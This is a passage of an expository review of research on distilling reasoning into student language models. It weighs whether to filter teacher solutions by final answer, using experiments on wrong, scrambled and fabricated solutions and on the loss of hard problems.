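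Both correct-only and wrong-only training seem to have mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without greatly increasing the range of problems it could solve. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base got 19.1% of single attempts right and solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Correct-only training raised these figures to 42.8% and 69.6%, and wrong-only training raised them to 43.2% and 69.5%.

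Yu and colleagues also compared the students' internal activations on 128 MATH problems. The student trained on correct solutions and the one trained on wrong solutions had very similar activations, and both differed a lot from the untrained model.

This may explain the large penalty Chandra and colleagues found on Countdown, where students scored 16 to 20 points lower with wrong-only training. Without worked examples, none of their students could solve any Countdown problems before training, so they had to learn something closer to a new skill. Wrong solutions may help a student use its existing skills more reliably but be much less effective at teaching it new ones. No experiment has tested this directly.

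### Adding wrong solutions, and changing the teacher

Adding wrong solutions to correct ones can raise accuracy when correct solutions are scarce. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct solutions and got an average accuracy of 20.4%. When they added five wrong solutions for every correct one, accuracy rose to 26.4%, almost exactly what the same model reached with all 22,222 correct solutions and the standard loss. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew from 512 to 5,120.

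Some of the gain probably came from longer training. With 15 passes over the data and 128 solutions per update, training takes 60 updates on 512 solutions and 360 on 3,072. The result is still a good reason for a developer with very few correct solutions to keep the wrong ones.

The small penalty doesn't depend on using Qwen3-4B as the teacher. With Gemma3-12B-it, a teacher from a different model family, the penalty was 0.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.1 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

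The penalty was larger for one student when the solutions were long. Qwen3-4B has a thinking mode, in which it tries out approaches, rechecks them and backtracks. Solutions in this mode averaged about 9,000 tokens, compared with 1,300 in the main experiment. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.5% after training on correct long solutions and 44.4% after training on wrong ones, a penalty of 2.1 points. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the penalty was 0.5 points. The 4B student still kept 92% of its gain, and its larger penalty comes from a single comparison. But developers now train many reasoning models on long solutions, so a penalty that appears mainly with these would matter more than the overall average suggests.

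Yu and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They apply their conclusion only to local mistakes, not to reasoning that has broken down completely, because their teachers were competent and many of the wrong solutions were nearly right, like the one with the shifted range. They also used no student with more than 14 billion parameters. In the comparisons of correct and wrong solutions, which support the main claim, the largest student had 8 billion.

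### Scrambled numbers and scrambled steps

An earlier experiment used a larger student and long solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length. They also fine-tuned separate copies of the student on an equal number of wrong solutions and on versions of the correct ones damaged in various ways. The scores are averages (in %) over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

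| Training set | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Correct solutions, 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Correct solutions, all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct solutions, all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Correct solutions, all steps deleted | 49.5 |
| Correct solutions, all steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

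Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters far more than its content. Replacing 70% of the digits filled the solutions with statements like "1 + 1 = 3" but lowered the student model's accuracy by only 4.3 points. Shuffling the steps lowered it by 10.2 points, although each step was still sound. The student trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

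Li and colleagues shuffled the steps only in the exploratory part of each solution and left the final write-up and its answer unchanged. A filter that checks the answer would therefore keep all the shuffled solutions, even though training on them left the student slightly worse than before. It would also reject every solution in the wrong-answer set, which raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Because no teacher produces shuffled solutions, the experiment shows what the filter can't detect but doesn't describe ordinary data.

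The loss from training on wrong solutions is larger than the paper's phrase "only 3.2 points lower" suggests. Correct solutions raised the average by 9.6 points, so the student trained on wrong ones lost a third of the gain. But most of the difference comes from AIME 2024, where that student solved 9 of the 30 problems instead of 12. The experiment is also noisy. When Li and colleagues deleted 20% of phrases such as "wait" from the correct solutions, the average fell to 62.3%, but when they deleted 50% it was 65.9%. There is no obvious reason for the smaller change to do more damage, so a difference of about 3 points may well be chance.

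The drop to 2.7% shows that content does matter at some point. A student model trained without any sensible numbers presumably learns to write random ones.

For this student, the kind of solution mattered much more than whether it was right, and short solutions did surprisingly badly. Deleting all the exploratory steps left correct and fairly detailed explanations, but training on them lowered accuracy by 7 points. Li and colleagues also trained the student on short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of problems with worked solutions. This lowered its average to 43.8%, about 19 points below that of the student trained on long solutions with wrong answers.

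### Better results outside the training subject

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that student models learned more from wrong solutions than from correct ones when the test covered a different subject from the training data.

Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, wrote solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. They left out solutions longer than 8,192 tokens so that all of them were complete, and built correct-only and wrong-only sets of equal size. Each mathematics set had about 3,600 solutions and each MMLU set about 8,700. They trained five students for 20 epochs on each set.

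The table shows how much lower accuracy is when a model is trained only on wrong solutions. The general tests are MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Student | Trained on maths, tested on maths | Trained on maths, general tests | Trained on MMLU, general tests | Trained on MMLU, tested on maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | −10.9 | 2.3 | −3.0 |
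| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | −14.8 | 2.8 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.5 | −10.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −2.1 | −9.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.8 | −14.4 | −2.3 | −4.3 |

After training on mathematics, every student model scored at least 9.9 points higher on the general tests when its training solutions were wrong than when they were correct. Students trained on a mix of correct and wrong solutions kept nearly all of this advantage.

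Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the mistakes. Correct solutions to a problem tend to look alike, so a student model can quickly learn to reproduce them, including habits that only work in mathematics. Wrong solutions fail in many ways and are harder to fit. The training loss fell more slowly on them, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that the student was relying less on shortcuts. Students trained on wrong solutions were less certain about each next token while reasoning and used more words like "maybe" and "wait". Their reasoning was also slightly longer, but their final answers were not, so they weren't wordier in general.

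The advantage of training on wrong solutions was already large after five passes over the data, when Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.0% on MMLU-Pro with wrong mathematics solutions and 30.3% with correct ones. The advantage therefore seems unlikely to come only from overfitting during the full twenty passes over a few thousand solutions.

A bigger problem is that most of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may not be wrong. Tian and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, to sort them by type of error. It attributed 2,232 of the 3,660 to an incorrect reference answer and another 367 to grading software that misread a correct answer, for a total of 2,599 grading errors. Gemini may have classified too many plausible solutions as correct, but if its results are even roughly right, the comparison is mostly between two sets of correct solutions to different problems.

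Some of the remaining solutions do contain the kind of mistake that the explanation depends on. One problem includes a graph of the distance Sam drove between 6 and 11 a.m. The teacher read each unit on the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20, so it concluded that Sam drove 320 miles in five hours, at an average of 64 miles per hour. The correct figures are 160 miles and 32 miles per hour. The rest of the method is right, and the teacher checked its total by adding up the distance for each hour.

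The MMLU solutions give a cleaner test, because Gemini attributed only 2,024 of the 8,697 wrong marks to grading errors. On the general tests, all four Qwen students did better with correct solutions, and the penalty for wrong ones grew with the size of the student, from 2.3 points at 3 billion parameters to 5.0 at 32 billion. On mathematics, the smaller students did 3 to 4 points better with wrong solutions, but the two largest did not. The large advantage for wrong solutions appears only in the set where most of them may have been right. Because the penalty grew with size, results from small students may not carry over to large ones.

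### Solutions in a familiar style

Chandra and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why wrong solutions work so well, which is that a student model learns more easily from solutions that resemble what it would write itself. Correct and wrong solutions from the same teacher model are equally close to what the student would write, and both may be closer than solutions written by people.

Gemma-2-2B reached 29% on GSM8K after training on human-written solutions, all of them correct, and 40% after training on wrong solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39% and 59%. On MATH500, the wrong solutions still led to higher scores, but by only 2 points for Gemma and 4 for Llama. Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose score barely changed with fine-tuning, instead did 3 points better on MATH500 with the human-written solutions.

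The training loss at the start of fine-tuning roughly measures how familiar the solutions are, since the student has not yet learned from them. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH problems, this loss was 0.86 for human-written solutions, 0.57 for the teacher's correct solutions and 0.58 for its wrong ones.

To test the explanation, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human-written solutions without correcting them or adding detail. One of these solutions finds the probability that a random point in a square lies within one unit of the centre. The original begins by equating this with the probability that the point lies inside a circle. The paraphrase starts with an invitation to imagine the circle, then gives the same calculation and answer, π/16.

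Paraphrasing raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH500 from 17% to 20%. Gemma-2-9B improved from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% when it was trained on the teacher's own correct solutions. On the programming tasks in MBPP, all three students improved by 5 to 18 points. Since the mathematics hadn't changed, the improvement must have come from how the solutions were written.

It's less clear that familiarity caused the gains. Perplexity, another measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems too little to explain gains this large. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of closeness are indirect. In the example they print, the paraphrase also ends with a set phrase announcing the final answer, unlike the human solution. They graded students on final answers, so students may have gained partly by learning to present answers in the expected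 form.

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the problems the same and varied only who wrote the solutions. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems eight times each, and kept one correct solution to each of the roughly 34,000 it solved. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then tidied up these solutions for one version of the data and wrote new ones from scratch for another. A model trained to grade solutions scored both of GPT-5.2's versions higher than the originals. But the Qwen model averaged 37.1% after training on its own solutions, 34.1% after the tidied ones and 30.0% after the new ones.

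Those figures come from a loss that has the same effect on training as the −p alternative in Yu and colleagues' experiments. It gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so it favours familiar solutions. With the standard loss, the student's own solutions still did better than the tidied ones (22.7% against 19.6%), but the solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch did best, at 23.3%. The case for a familiar style is therefore weaker with the loss that most developers use.

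In a further test, a larger model from the student's family repaired the solutions while keeping the student's style, and the student regained the lost accuracy. Some developers now build training data in a similar way. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher and student take turns writing each solution. The teacher writes the reasoning and the student writes the connecting text.

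The results from Yu and colleagues fit this explanation too. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.2% after training on wrong solutions from Qwen3-4B, a close relative, and 38.5% after training on correct ones from Gemma3-12B-it. Short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT gave 22.8% with the standard loss and 37.4% with the alternative, but the alternative made hardly any difference with Qwen3-4B's solutions. This is probably because the short solutions contain more tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and the student does better when the loss pushes it less strongly to copy them. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the teachers differ in skill as well as style and the short solutions are for different problems.

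A familiar style can explain why training on a model's wrong solutions sometimes works better than training on people's correct ones, but the mistakes do so little harm only because the solutions are also partly right, as Chandra and colleagues recognise. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write deliberately absurd solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's starting loss on these was 0.59, so they were about as familiar to it as the teacher's ordinary solutions. Training on them lowered its MATH500 score from 12% to 8%.

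## The view that filtering by answer throws away the hard problems

Filtering solutions by their answers also changes which problems the student is trained on. A teacher fails more often on hard problems, so discarding its wrong solutions removes a disproportionate share of those problems. Researchers who stress this effect mostly accept that wrong solutions do some harm, but they argue that losing the hard problems can do more harm.

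### How the filter changes the mix of problems

Suppose a developer has 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones, and the teacher writes one solution to each. It solves 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones.

| Training set | Easy | Hard | Total | Share that is hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Correct-only | 450 | 100 | 550 | 18% |
| Wrong-only | 50 | 400 | 450 | 89% |

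The filter turns a half-and-half set into one that is about 18% hard, and it also removes 45% of the data.

Sampling more solutions keeps most hard problems in the data but leaves them underrepresented. If the teacher makes 16 independent attempts at each problem, it solves 97% of the hard ones at least once. But it writes about 14 correct solutions to each easy problem and three to each hard one, so hard problems still supply only 18% of the correct solutions. Keeping at most one correct solution per problem would raise their share to 49%.

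The size of the effect therefore depends on the teacher, the number of attempts and any limit per problem. In the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, nearly all the programs passed the filter, so it can't have removed many questions. This may be one reason the filter helped there.

When a wrong-only set is this much harder, the measured penalty is the harm from the mistakes minus the benefit of the harder problems. If the mistakes lower a student's accuracy by 4 points and the harder problems raise it by 3, the penalty is 1 point, and the mistakes look almost harmless. If harder problems do teach students more, the mistakes could have done more harm than the small penalty that Yu, Liang and colleagues measured.

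### Whether hard problems teach more

The argument holds only if student models learn more from hard problems than from easy ones. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of using a language model to invent mathematics problems. They generated 150,000 problems with each method, had the same teacher model solve them, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on each set without filtering the solutions. The student scored 57.2% on MATH after training on new problems written in the style of a few examples, and 61.0% after training on existing problems made harder by adding reasoning steps. The harder problems also led to a higher score on GSM8K, an easier test (85.3% against 81.9%).

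Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, measured difficulty more directly, using the share of a model's attempts that reached the intended answer. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT create new problems by altering those in the MATH training set, and a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, attempted each one 16 times. They then built training sets of equal size, with one solution per problem that reached the intended answer. With about 33,000 solutions, a student trained on problems that Gemma-2-9B usually failed (an average success rate of 20%) scored over 2.5 points higher on MATH than one trained on problems that Gemma-2-9B usually solved (80%).

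The choice of questions made a larger difference in *OpenThoughts*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 solutions at a time. The student averaged 56.6% on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500 when the mathematics questions were chosen at random, and 66.0% when they were the ones that drew the longest responses from GPT-4.1-mini. Selecting for long responses isn't quite the same as selecting for hard questions, though. The average was only 59.3% with the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest.

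In other experiments, hard problems added little benefit. Yu and colleagues got nearly the full gain from problems the student could already solve. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy examples often did about as well on hard tests as models trained on hard examples. They point out that hard examples cost more to collect and contain more labelling errors, so easy data may be the better choice even for a developer who cares about hard tests.

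Training on hard problems probably improves accuracy, at least in mathematics, but only by a few points in most of these experiments. The filter would have to remove many of them to do more harm than good.

### Filters against random samples of the same size

*OpenThoughts* compared filtered solutions with equally large random samples of unfiltered ones in mathematics, code and science. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote 63,200 solutions in each subject, usually 16 per question. The researchers applied a filter and drew 31,600 of the remaining solutions.

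Two of their filters selected for correctness without using reference answers. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each solution was correct. In the other, it selected the solutions that matched the most common answer to the question or, for code, the programs that did the same thing as most of the others. The table gives the student's average score (in %) on tests in the subject it trained on.

| Subject | Random half | Judged correct | Most common answer | All 63,200 solutions |
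| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 64.8 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| Code | 25.1 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Science | 48.8 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 51.9 |

In mathematics and science, both filters did 1.7 to 3.4 points worse than choosing solutions at random. The standard error of each difference is between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the results are fairly convincing together but not individually. In code, the filters did slightly better than random selection. Training on everything gave the highest score in all three subjects but used twice as much data.

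The loss in mathematics is about what one would expect if the filters removed hard problems. A random half leaves about eight solutions for each question, while a filter for correctness can leave 16 for an easy question and none for a hard one. But GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, and it may have rejected many correct solutions. The filters also didn't lower every score, since students trained on the filtered mathematics solutions scored about 2 points higher on the science tests than the student trained on a random half.

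No filter clearly beat using all the solutions, so the researchers dropped verification from OpenThoughts3. That makes sense for a developer who has already paid for the solutions, but an accurate filter with reliable reference answers might still have done better than GPT-4o-mini.

Programs are easier to check because a developer can run them. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) ran the programs in *OpenCodeReasoning*, a large set of solutions to competitive programming problems, and found that removing those that failed lowered benchmark accuracy. They accepted some wrong solutions to keep a wider variety of problems.

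Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2024), working with the mathematics dataset *OpenMathInstruct-2*, found that a student model's accuracy held up when as much as about 20% of its training solutions were low-quality. If a dataset is already below that level, stricter filtering can improve accuracy only slightly and may still remove some hard problems.

### Fifteen problems against thirteen

The largest reported loss from filtering is in *Hint Tuning*, which describes a way to make reasoning models less long-winded. A model wrote solutions to 1,000 difficult problems, and 421 were correct. A student model trained on all 1,000 solutions got 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions got 43.3% and 33.3%.

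The researchers attribute this to the filter mostly removing long, exploratory solutions to hard problems. The standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. The student trained on the filtered set also wrote less on hard problems, averaging 9,300 tokens on HMMT compared with 15,600 for the other student.

But each test has only 30 problems, and every score in the comparison is a whole number of problems out of 30. The gap is 15 problems to 13 on AIME and 16 to 10 on HMMT. The standard error of each difference is about 13 percentage points, so even the HMMT gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The comparison doesn't name the student, but its scores before training match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts at each problem, that model scores only 32.7% on HMMT after training on all 1,000 solutions, slightly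 below the 33.3% that the student trained on filtered data scored in the comparison.

The filtered set was also less than half the size of the unfiltered one, and the experiment had no random sample of 421 solutions to compare it with. The difference in size could therefore explain some of the gap.

The method's training data is also unusual. Where a weaker model could solve a problem without help, the researchers replaced the reasoning with a short phrase such as "I don't need deep thinking". Where it needed a hint, they kept only the opening of the reasoning. Only 382 examples, for problems the weaker model failed even with hints, had the full reasoning. If the filter removed mainly these full-reasoning examples, the rest would have taught the student to stop thinking early. The same filter might do much less damage to ordinary worked solutions.

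On AIME, both students did far worse than the model before any fine-tuning, which got 73.3%. Both ways of fine-tuning shortened the answers but lowered accuracy, so comparing them gives weak evidence about how to raise accuracy.

### When the filter rejects correct solutions

The filter removes hard problems that the teacher got wrong. It can also reject correct solutions by mistake, and these mistakes tend to be on hard problems too.

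Seegmiller and colleagues tested a solvability filter, in which a language model judges whether a problem has a solution before anyone trains on it. Developers use such filters on invented problems because some of these make no sense. The researchers applied the filter to MATH500, whose problems all have known solutions.

| MATH difficulty level | Problems | Rejected as unsolvable | Share rejected |
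| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 66 | 49% |

The filter rejected 30% of these genuine problems overall and nearly half of the hardest. The judging model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, seems to have labelled problems unsolvable partly because they were difficult. The same filter kept only 70,000 of the 150,000 invented problems. A student trained on those got 58.2% on MATH, compared with 61.1% for a student trained on the first solution to every problem.

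Filtering by answer can also discard good solutions when the reference answers are wrong. For *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI team extracted competition-level problems from web pages and PDFs and had a model write solutions. When the team rejected solutions that disagreed with the answers in the source documents, the trained model's performance fell. Many of the disagreements came from faulty extraction, such as a missing condition in the problem, and not from errors in the solutions.

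A filter based on agreement worked better. The team generated eight solutions to each problem and kept those with the most common answer if at least half the solutions gave it. Otherwise, they dropped the problem. This raised performance, and moving the threshold to 37.5% or 75% made little difference. The report gives no scores for either filter. The training also took place in a late stage of pretraining, before any supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over exactly to fine-tuning.

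The agreement filter helped even though it removes more hard problems than a check against a correct reference does, which is some evidence against the view that losing hard problems is the main danger. In the earlier example, a teacher that solves a hard problem 20% of the time will get at least four of eight attempts right only 6% of the time. If its wrong answers rarely match each other, hard problems will supply about 3% of the solutions the filter keeps, compared with 18% under an ordinary answer filter.

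One likely reason is that the team had already selected for difficulty. It kept only competition-level problems, about 8% of the pool at that stage, so even the easier ones left were hard by ordinary standards. The filter also removed many incomplete or ambiguous problems, because lack of agreement is a sign of those flaws. The team still found signs that difficulty matters. Training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered performance on hard tests, and so did excluding solutions longer than 8,000 tokens.

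Problems written by a model have both kinds of fault, because the model can also get the intended answer wrong. Havrilla and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash solve their problems independently and counted a problem as valid if Gemini's answer matched the intended one. Problems on which Gemma-2-9B had reached the intended answer less often were less likely to be valid.

When the intended answer is wrong, the filter discards correct solutions and keeps the ones that reach the same wrong answer. The hard training sets in this study must have contained more of these wrong solutions than the easy sets, but the students trained on them still did better on MATH. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can tolerate a good deal of faulty reasoning. The result also suggests that, for this student, the benefit of harder problems outweighed the harm from the extra errors.

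### The same problems with better solutions

Separating the two effects requires training sets with the same problems and the same number of solutions, so that only the quality of the solutions varies. Seegmiller and colleagues came close to this when they compared six ways of choosing among three solutions to each of their 150,000 invented problems. The problems had no reference answers, so they used agreement between the solutions to judge which were likely to be correct. The table shows the student's accuracy (%) for four of the methods. The last two columns are for samples of 45,000 solutions from each set.

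| Solutions kept | Size | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K, 45,000 | MATH, 45,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only where all three agree | 45,000 | 82.9 | 56.4 | 82.9 | 56.4 |
| Only where at least two agree | 90,000 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 56.1 |
| Majority solution, or the first if all differ | 150,000 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 56.6 |
| Always the first | 150,000 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 83.4 | 55.8 |

The second and third rows differ by 60,000 problems for which the teacher gave three different answers. At most one of three different answers can be right, so at least two-thirds of the added solutions are probably wrong. The share may be lower if some answers counted as different were equivalent. Adding these solutions raised accuracy by 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH. Each gain is only about one and a half standard errors, but there is no sign that the roughly 40,000 wrong solutions did net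 harm.

With datasets of equal size, the strictest filter was no better than no filter. It scored 0.6 points higher on MATH and 0.5 lower on GSM8K, although more than a third of the unfiltered solutions were probably wrong. This could mean that the harm from mistakes and the benefit of harder problems cancelled out, or that neither mattered much.

The last two rows can help decide between these explanations because they cover the same 150,000 problems with one solution each. They differ only where two other solutions agreed with each other but not with the first, which should be about 15,000 problems, a tenth of the set. Replacing those first solutions with the majority's raised the GSM8K score by 1.6 points and lowered the MATH score by 0.2. Neither change is clearly different from zero, so the test suggests that correcting a tenth of the solutions improves accuracy little, though it can't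 rule out a gain of about a point.

A larger change in the solutions had a larger effect. In another experiment, Seegmiller and colleagues generated 50,000 problems with the same method and model as before, but replaced the teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The student's MATH score fell from 56.4% to 49.3%, while its GSM8K score rose from 82.5% to 85.1%. The weaker teacher presumably made many more mistakes on the harder problems, and its solutions may have been closer to what the student, a DeepSeek model, would write itself. The fall on MATH is too large to be chance, but the teachers differ in style and method as well as accuracy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers.

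Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that covering more problems matters more than having only reliable solutions. Their results support this for a developer with a fixed set of generated problems and no reference answers. They got their highest average score (73.7% over the two tests) by keeping every problem and choosing the majority solution where there was one. A developer can therefore use agreement to pick the better solution without discarding any problems.

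### Keeping the filter and sampling hard problems more often

Supporters of the answer filter reply that if it leaves too few solutions to hard problems, the teacher can make more attempts at them. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *DART-Math*. They observed that ordinary rejection sampling produces data heavily biased towards easy problems and often finds no correct solution to the hardest ones. So they gave hard problems more attempts and kept only the correct solutions. In one version they aimed for the same number of correct solutions to every problem, and in the other they collected more for harder problems. Students trained on these sets did better than those trained on ordinary filtered data.

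This shows that the bias towards easy problems comes from both the filter and how developers sample, and that developers can correct it without training on wrong solutions. It doesn't show that correct solutions to hard problems are better than wrong ones, because the comparison was with filtered data that had fewer hard problems.

The main drawback is the number of attempts that hard problems require. On average, a teacher that solves a problem 90% of the time needs 1.1 attempts to produce a correct solution. It needs five attempts at a success rate of 20% and 100 at a success rate of 1%. If it can't solve the problem at all, the developer has to choose between a wrong solution and none. Wrong solutions to hard problems are most likely to be worth keeping in this situation, because they don't displace correct ones.

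A simpler method is to discard some of the correct solutions to easy problems. Havrilla and colleagues removed 75% of their solutions to problems that Gemma-2-9B solved at least half the time. This raised accuracy slightly when they started from 100,000 generated problems but lowered it when they started from 300,000. In the second case, it cut the training set from 500,000 solutions to 350,000. The larger set may already have contained enough hard problems for the student model, so removing solutions to easy ones only reduced the amount of data.

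Sampling hard problems more often also increases the harm from wrong reference answers. If 5% of a developer's reference answers are wrong and the teacher solves 95% of the other problems, about half of the problems it appears to fail will have wrong reference answers. A method that keeps sampling until a solution matches will use many of its samples on these problems, and any solution it accepts for them will be wrong because it matches a wrong answer. A developer would do well to check the reference answers to the apparently hardest problems before giving those problems more attempts.

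## How wrong the wrong solutions are

The answer filter rejects both solutions with a slip in the last line and solutions that are complete nonsense, but the two kinds probably don't do equal harm. Yu, Liang and colleagues found a penalty of about one point, but the wrong solutions they trained their student models on were often nearly correct. Worse solutions do more damage, and some of the most damaging have the right final answer.

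### Solutions invented from start to finish

In an extreme case, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write absurd solutions to MATH problems. Each solution had to stay related to its problem, and if it reached the right answer, the researchers resampled until they got a wrong one. One problem is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The answer is 3, but the fabricated solution divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24 and then by 4, divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26.

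They mixed these solutions with the teacher's correct ones and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Share of fabricated solutions | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The same student scored 19% after training on the teacher's ordinary wrong solutions and 12% before any training.

Accuracy fell by about 4 points for each additional quarter of the solutions that was fabricated. With 500 test problems, the standard error of the difference between neighbouring rows is about 2 points, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The overall fall from 23% to 8% is far too large to be due to chance. A set of only ordinary wrong solutions did slightly less harm than a set with a quarter of its solutions fabricated.

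Each score is the student's best during training, so the student in the last row never got back to its initial 12%. The cause of the loss is less clear for the mixtures, because more fabricated solutions also meant a smaller share of correct ones, and Chandra and colleagues report no results for students trained on only the correct part of each mixture.

### What a hand check found

To see how wrong ordinary solutions are, Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two teacher models, Gemma-2-27B-IT and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

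| Final answer | Reasoning | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Correct throughout | 6 | 8 |
| Right | Faulty | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Minor problems | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong throughout | 4 | 3 |

In one of their examples, the filter keeps the worse of two solutions. The problem asks how many ways a student can pick four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the four must include English and at least one mathematics course. There are three ways with both mathematics courses, three with only Algebra and three with only Geometry, so the answer is 9. One of the teacher's solutions gets 9 by counting the three ways with both courses three times under different names. Another splits the problem into the correct cases but counts 6 ways instead of 3 in two of them, and gets 15. The filter keeps the first solution and discards the second, although a student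 model would learn more from the second.

Twenty solutions per teacher is a very small sample. If 4 of 10 right-answer solutions have faulty reasoning, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The sample may also overstate that share, because Chandra and colleagues took the right and wrong solutions from the same questions. This leaves out every question that the teacher always gets right, where faulty reasoning is presumably rarer.

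*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a larger audit, found much less faulty reasoning behind right answers. Of the 237 solutions it examined, 24 had a correct final answer but an error in the reasoning. In eight of these, the error was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic error that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two reached the right answer without a valid argument. How often a filter passes bad reasoning therefore depends heavily on the teacher, the problems and what the grader counts as an error.

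### Errors that stay put and errors that spread

*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) compares local errors with errors that corrupt every later step. It uses arithmetic because a program can write out each step and add errors in a controlled way.

For example, a solution to 47 + 38 adds 7 and 8, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A local error changes a digit after the program has finished, so the solution might show a carry of 4 but continue as if the carry were 1. A spreading error changes the carry while the program is still running, so the next line adds 4, 3 and 4, and the answer becomes 115. Havrilla and Iyer call local errors static noise and spreading errors dynamic noise.

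They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, on 20,000 solutions per task and tested it on 1,000 new problems. The table shows how much noise the model tolerated when every training solution was noisy. The median task is to find the middle value in a list of up to ten numbers.

| Kind of error | Addition | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | Perfect with 70% of digits changed; learned nothing at 90% | Hardly affected with 25% of digits changed |
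| Spreading | Failed completely above an error rate of 50% | Could not reliably learn to halve a number above 30% |

The tolerance for local errors is less surprising when we consider how often the correct digit remains. Suppose a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine. If 70% of digits are changed, the correct digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one only about 8% of the time, so a student model that picks the most likely digit will be right. If 90% are changed, all ten digits are equally common, and the data contain no information about which one is correct.

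Havrilla and Iyer's explanation is that a model draws on several earlier steps when it predicts the next token, so it can make up for one bad step with good ones. After a spreading error, all the later steps are unreliable too. Spreading errors can also make solutions much longer, which may account for part of the difference. The two error rates also aren't on the same scale, since one spreading error alters many digits.

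They conclude that developers should remove solutions with many spreading errors but can often keep those with a moderate number of local ones. They also expect solutions from large models to contain mostly local errors. That may be true of a teacher's solutions overall, but it's doubtful for those an answer filter rejects. A local error in the middle of a solution doesn't change the final answer, so the filter keeps the solution. A rejected solution usually contains an error that spread, unless the error is in the last line.

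The nearly correct solution that Yu and colleagues print has a spreading error by this definition, because the wrong range for k affects every later line. Yet training on thousands of wrong solutions lowered their student models' accuracy by only about a point. One likely reason is that a solution with one mistake in ten steps has far fewer errors than the solutions that caused Pythia to fail. The student models could also already solve some of the problems, whereas Pythia had to learn a specific written procedure from the examples.

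### Right answers with invalid reasoning

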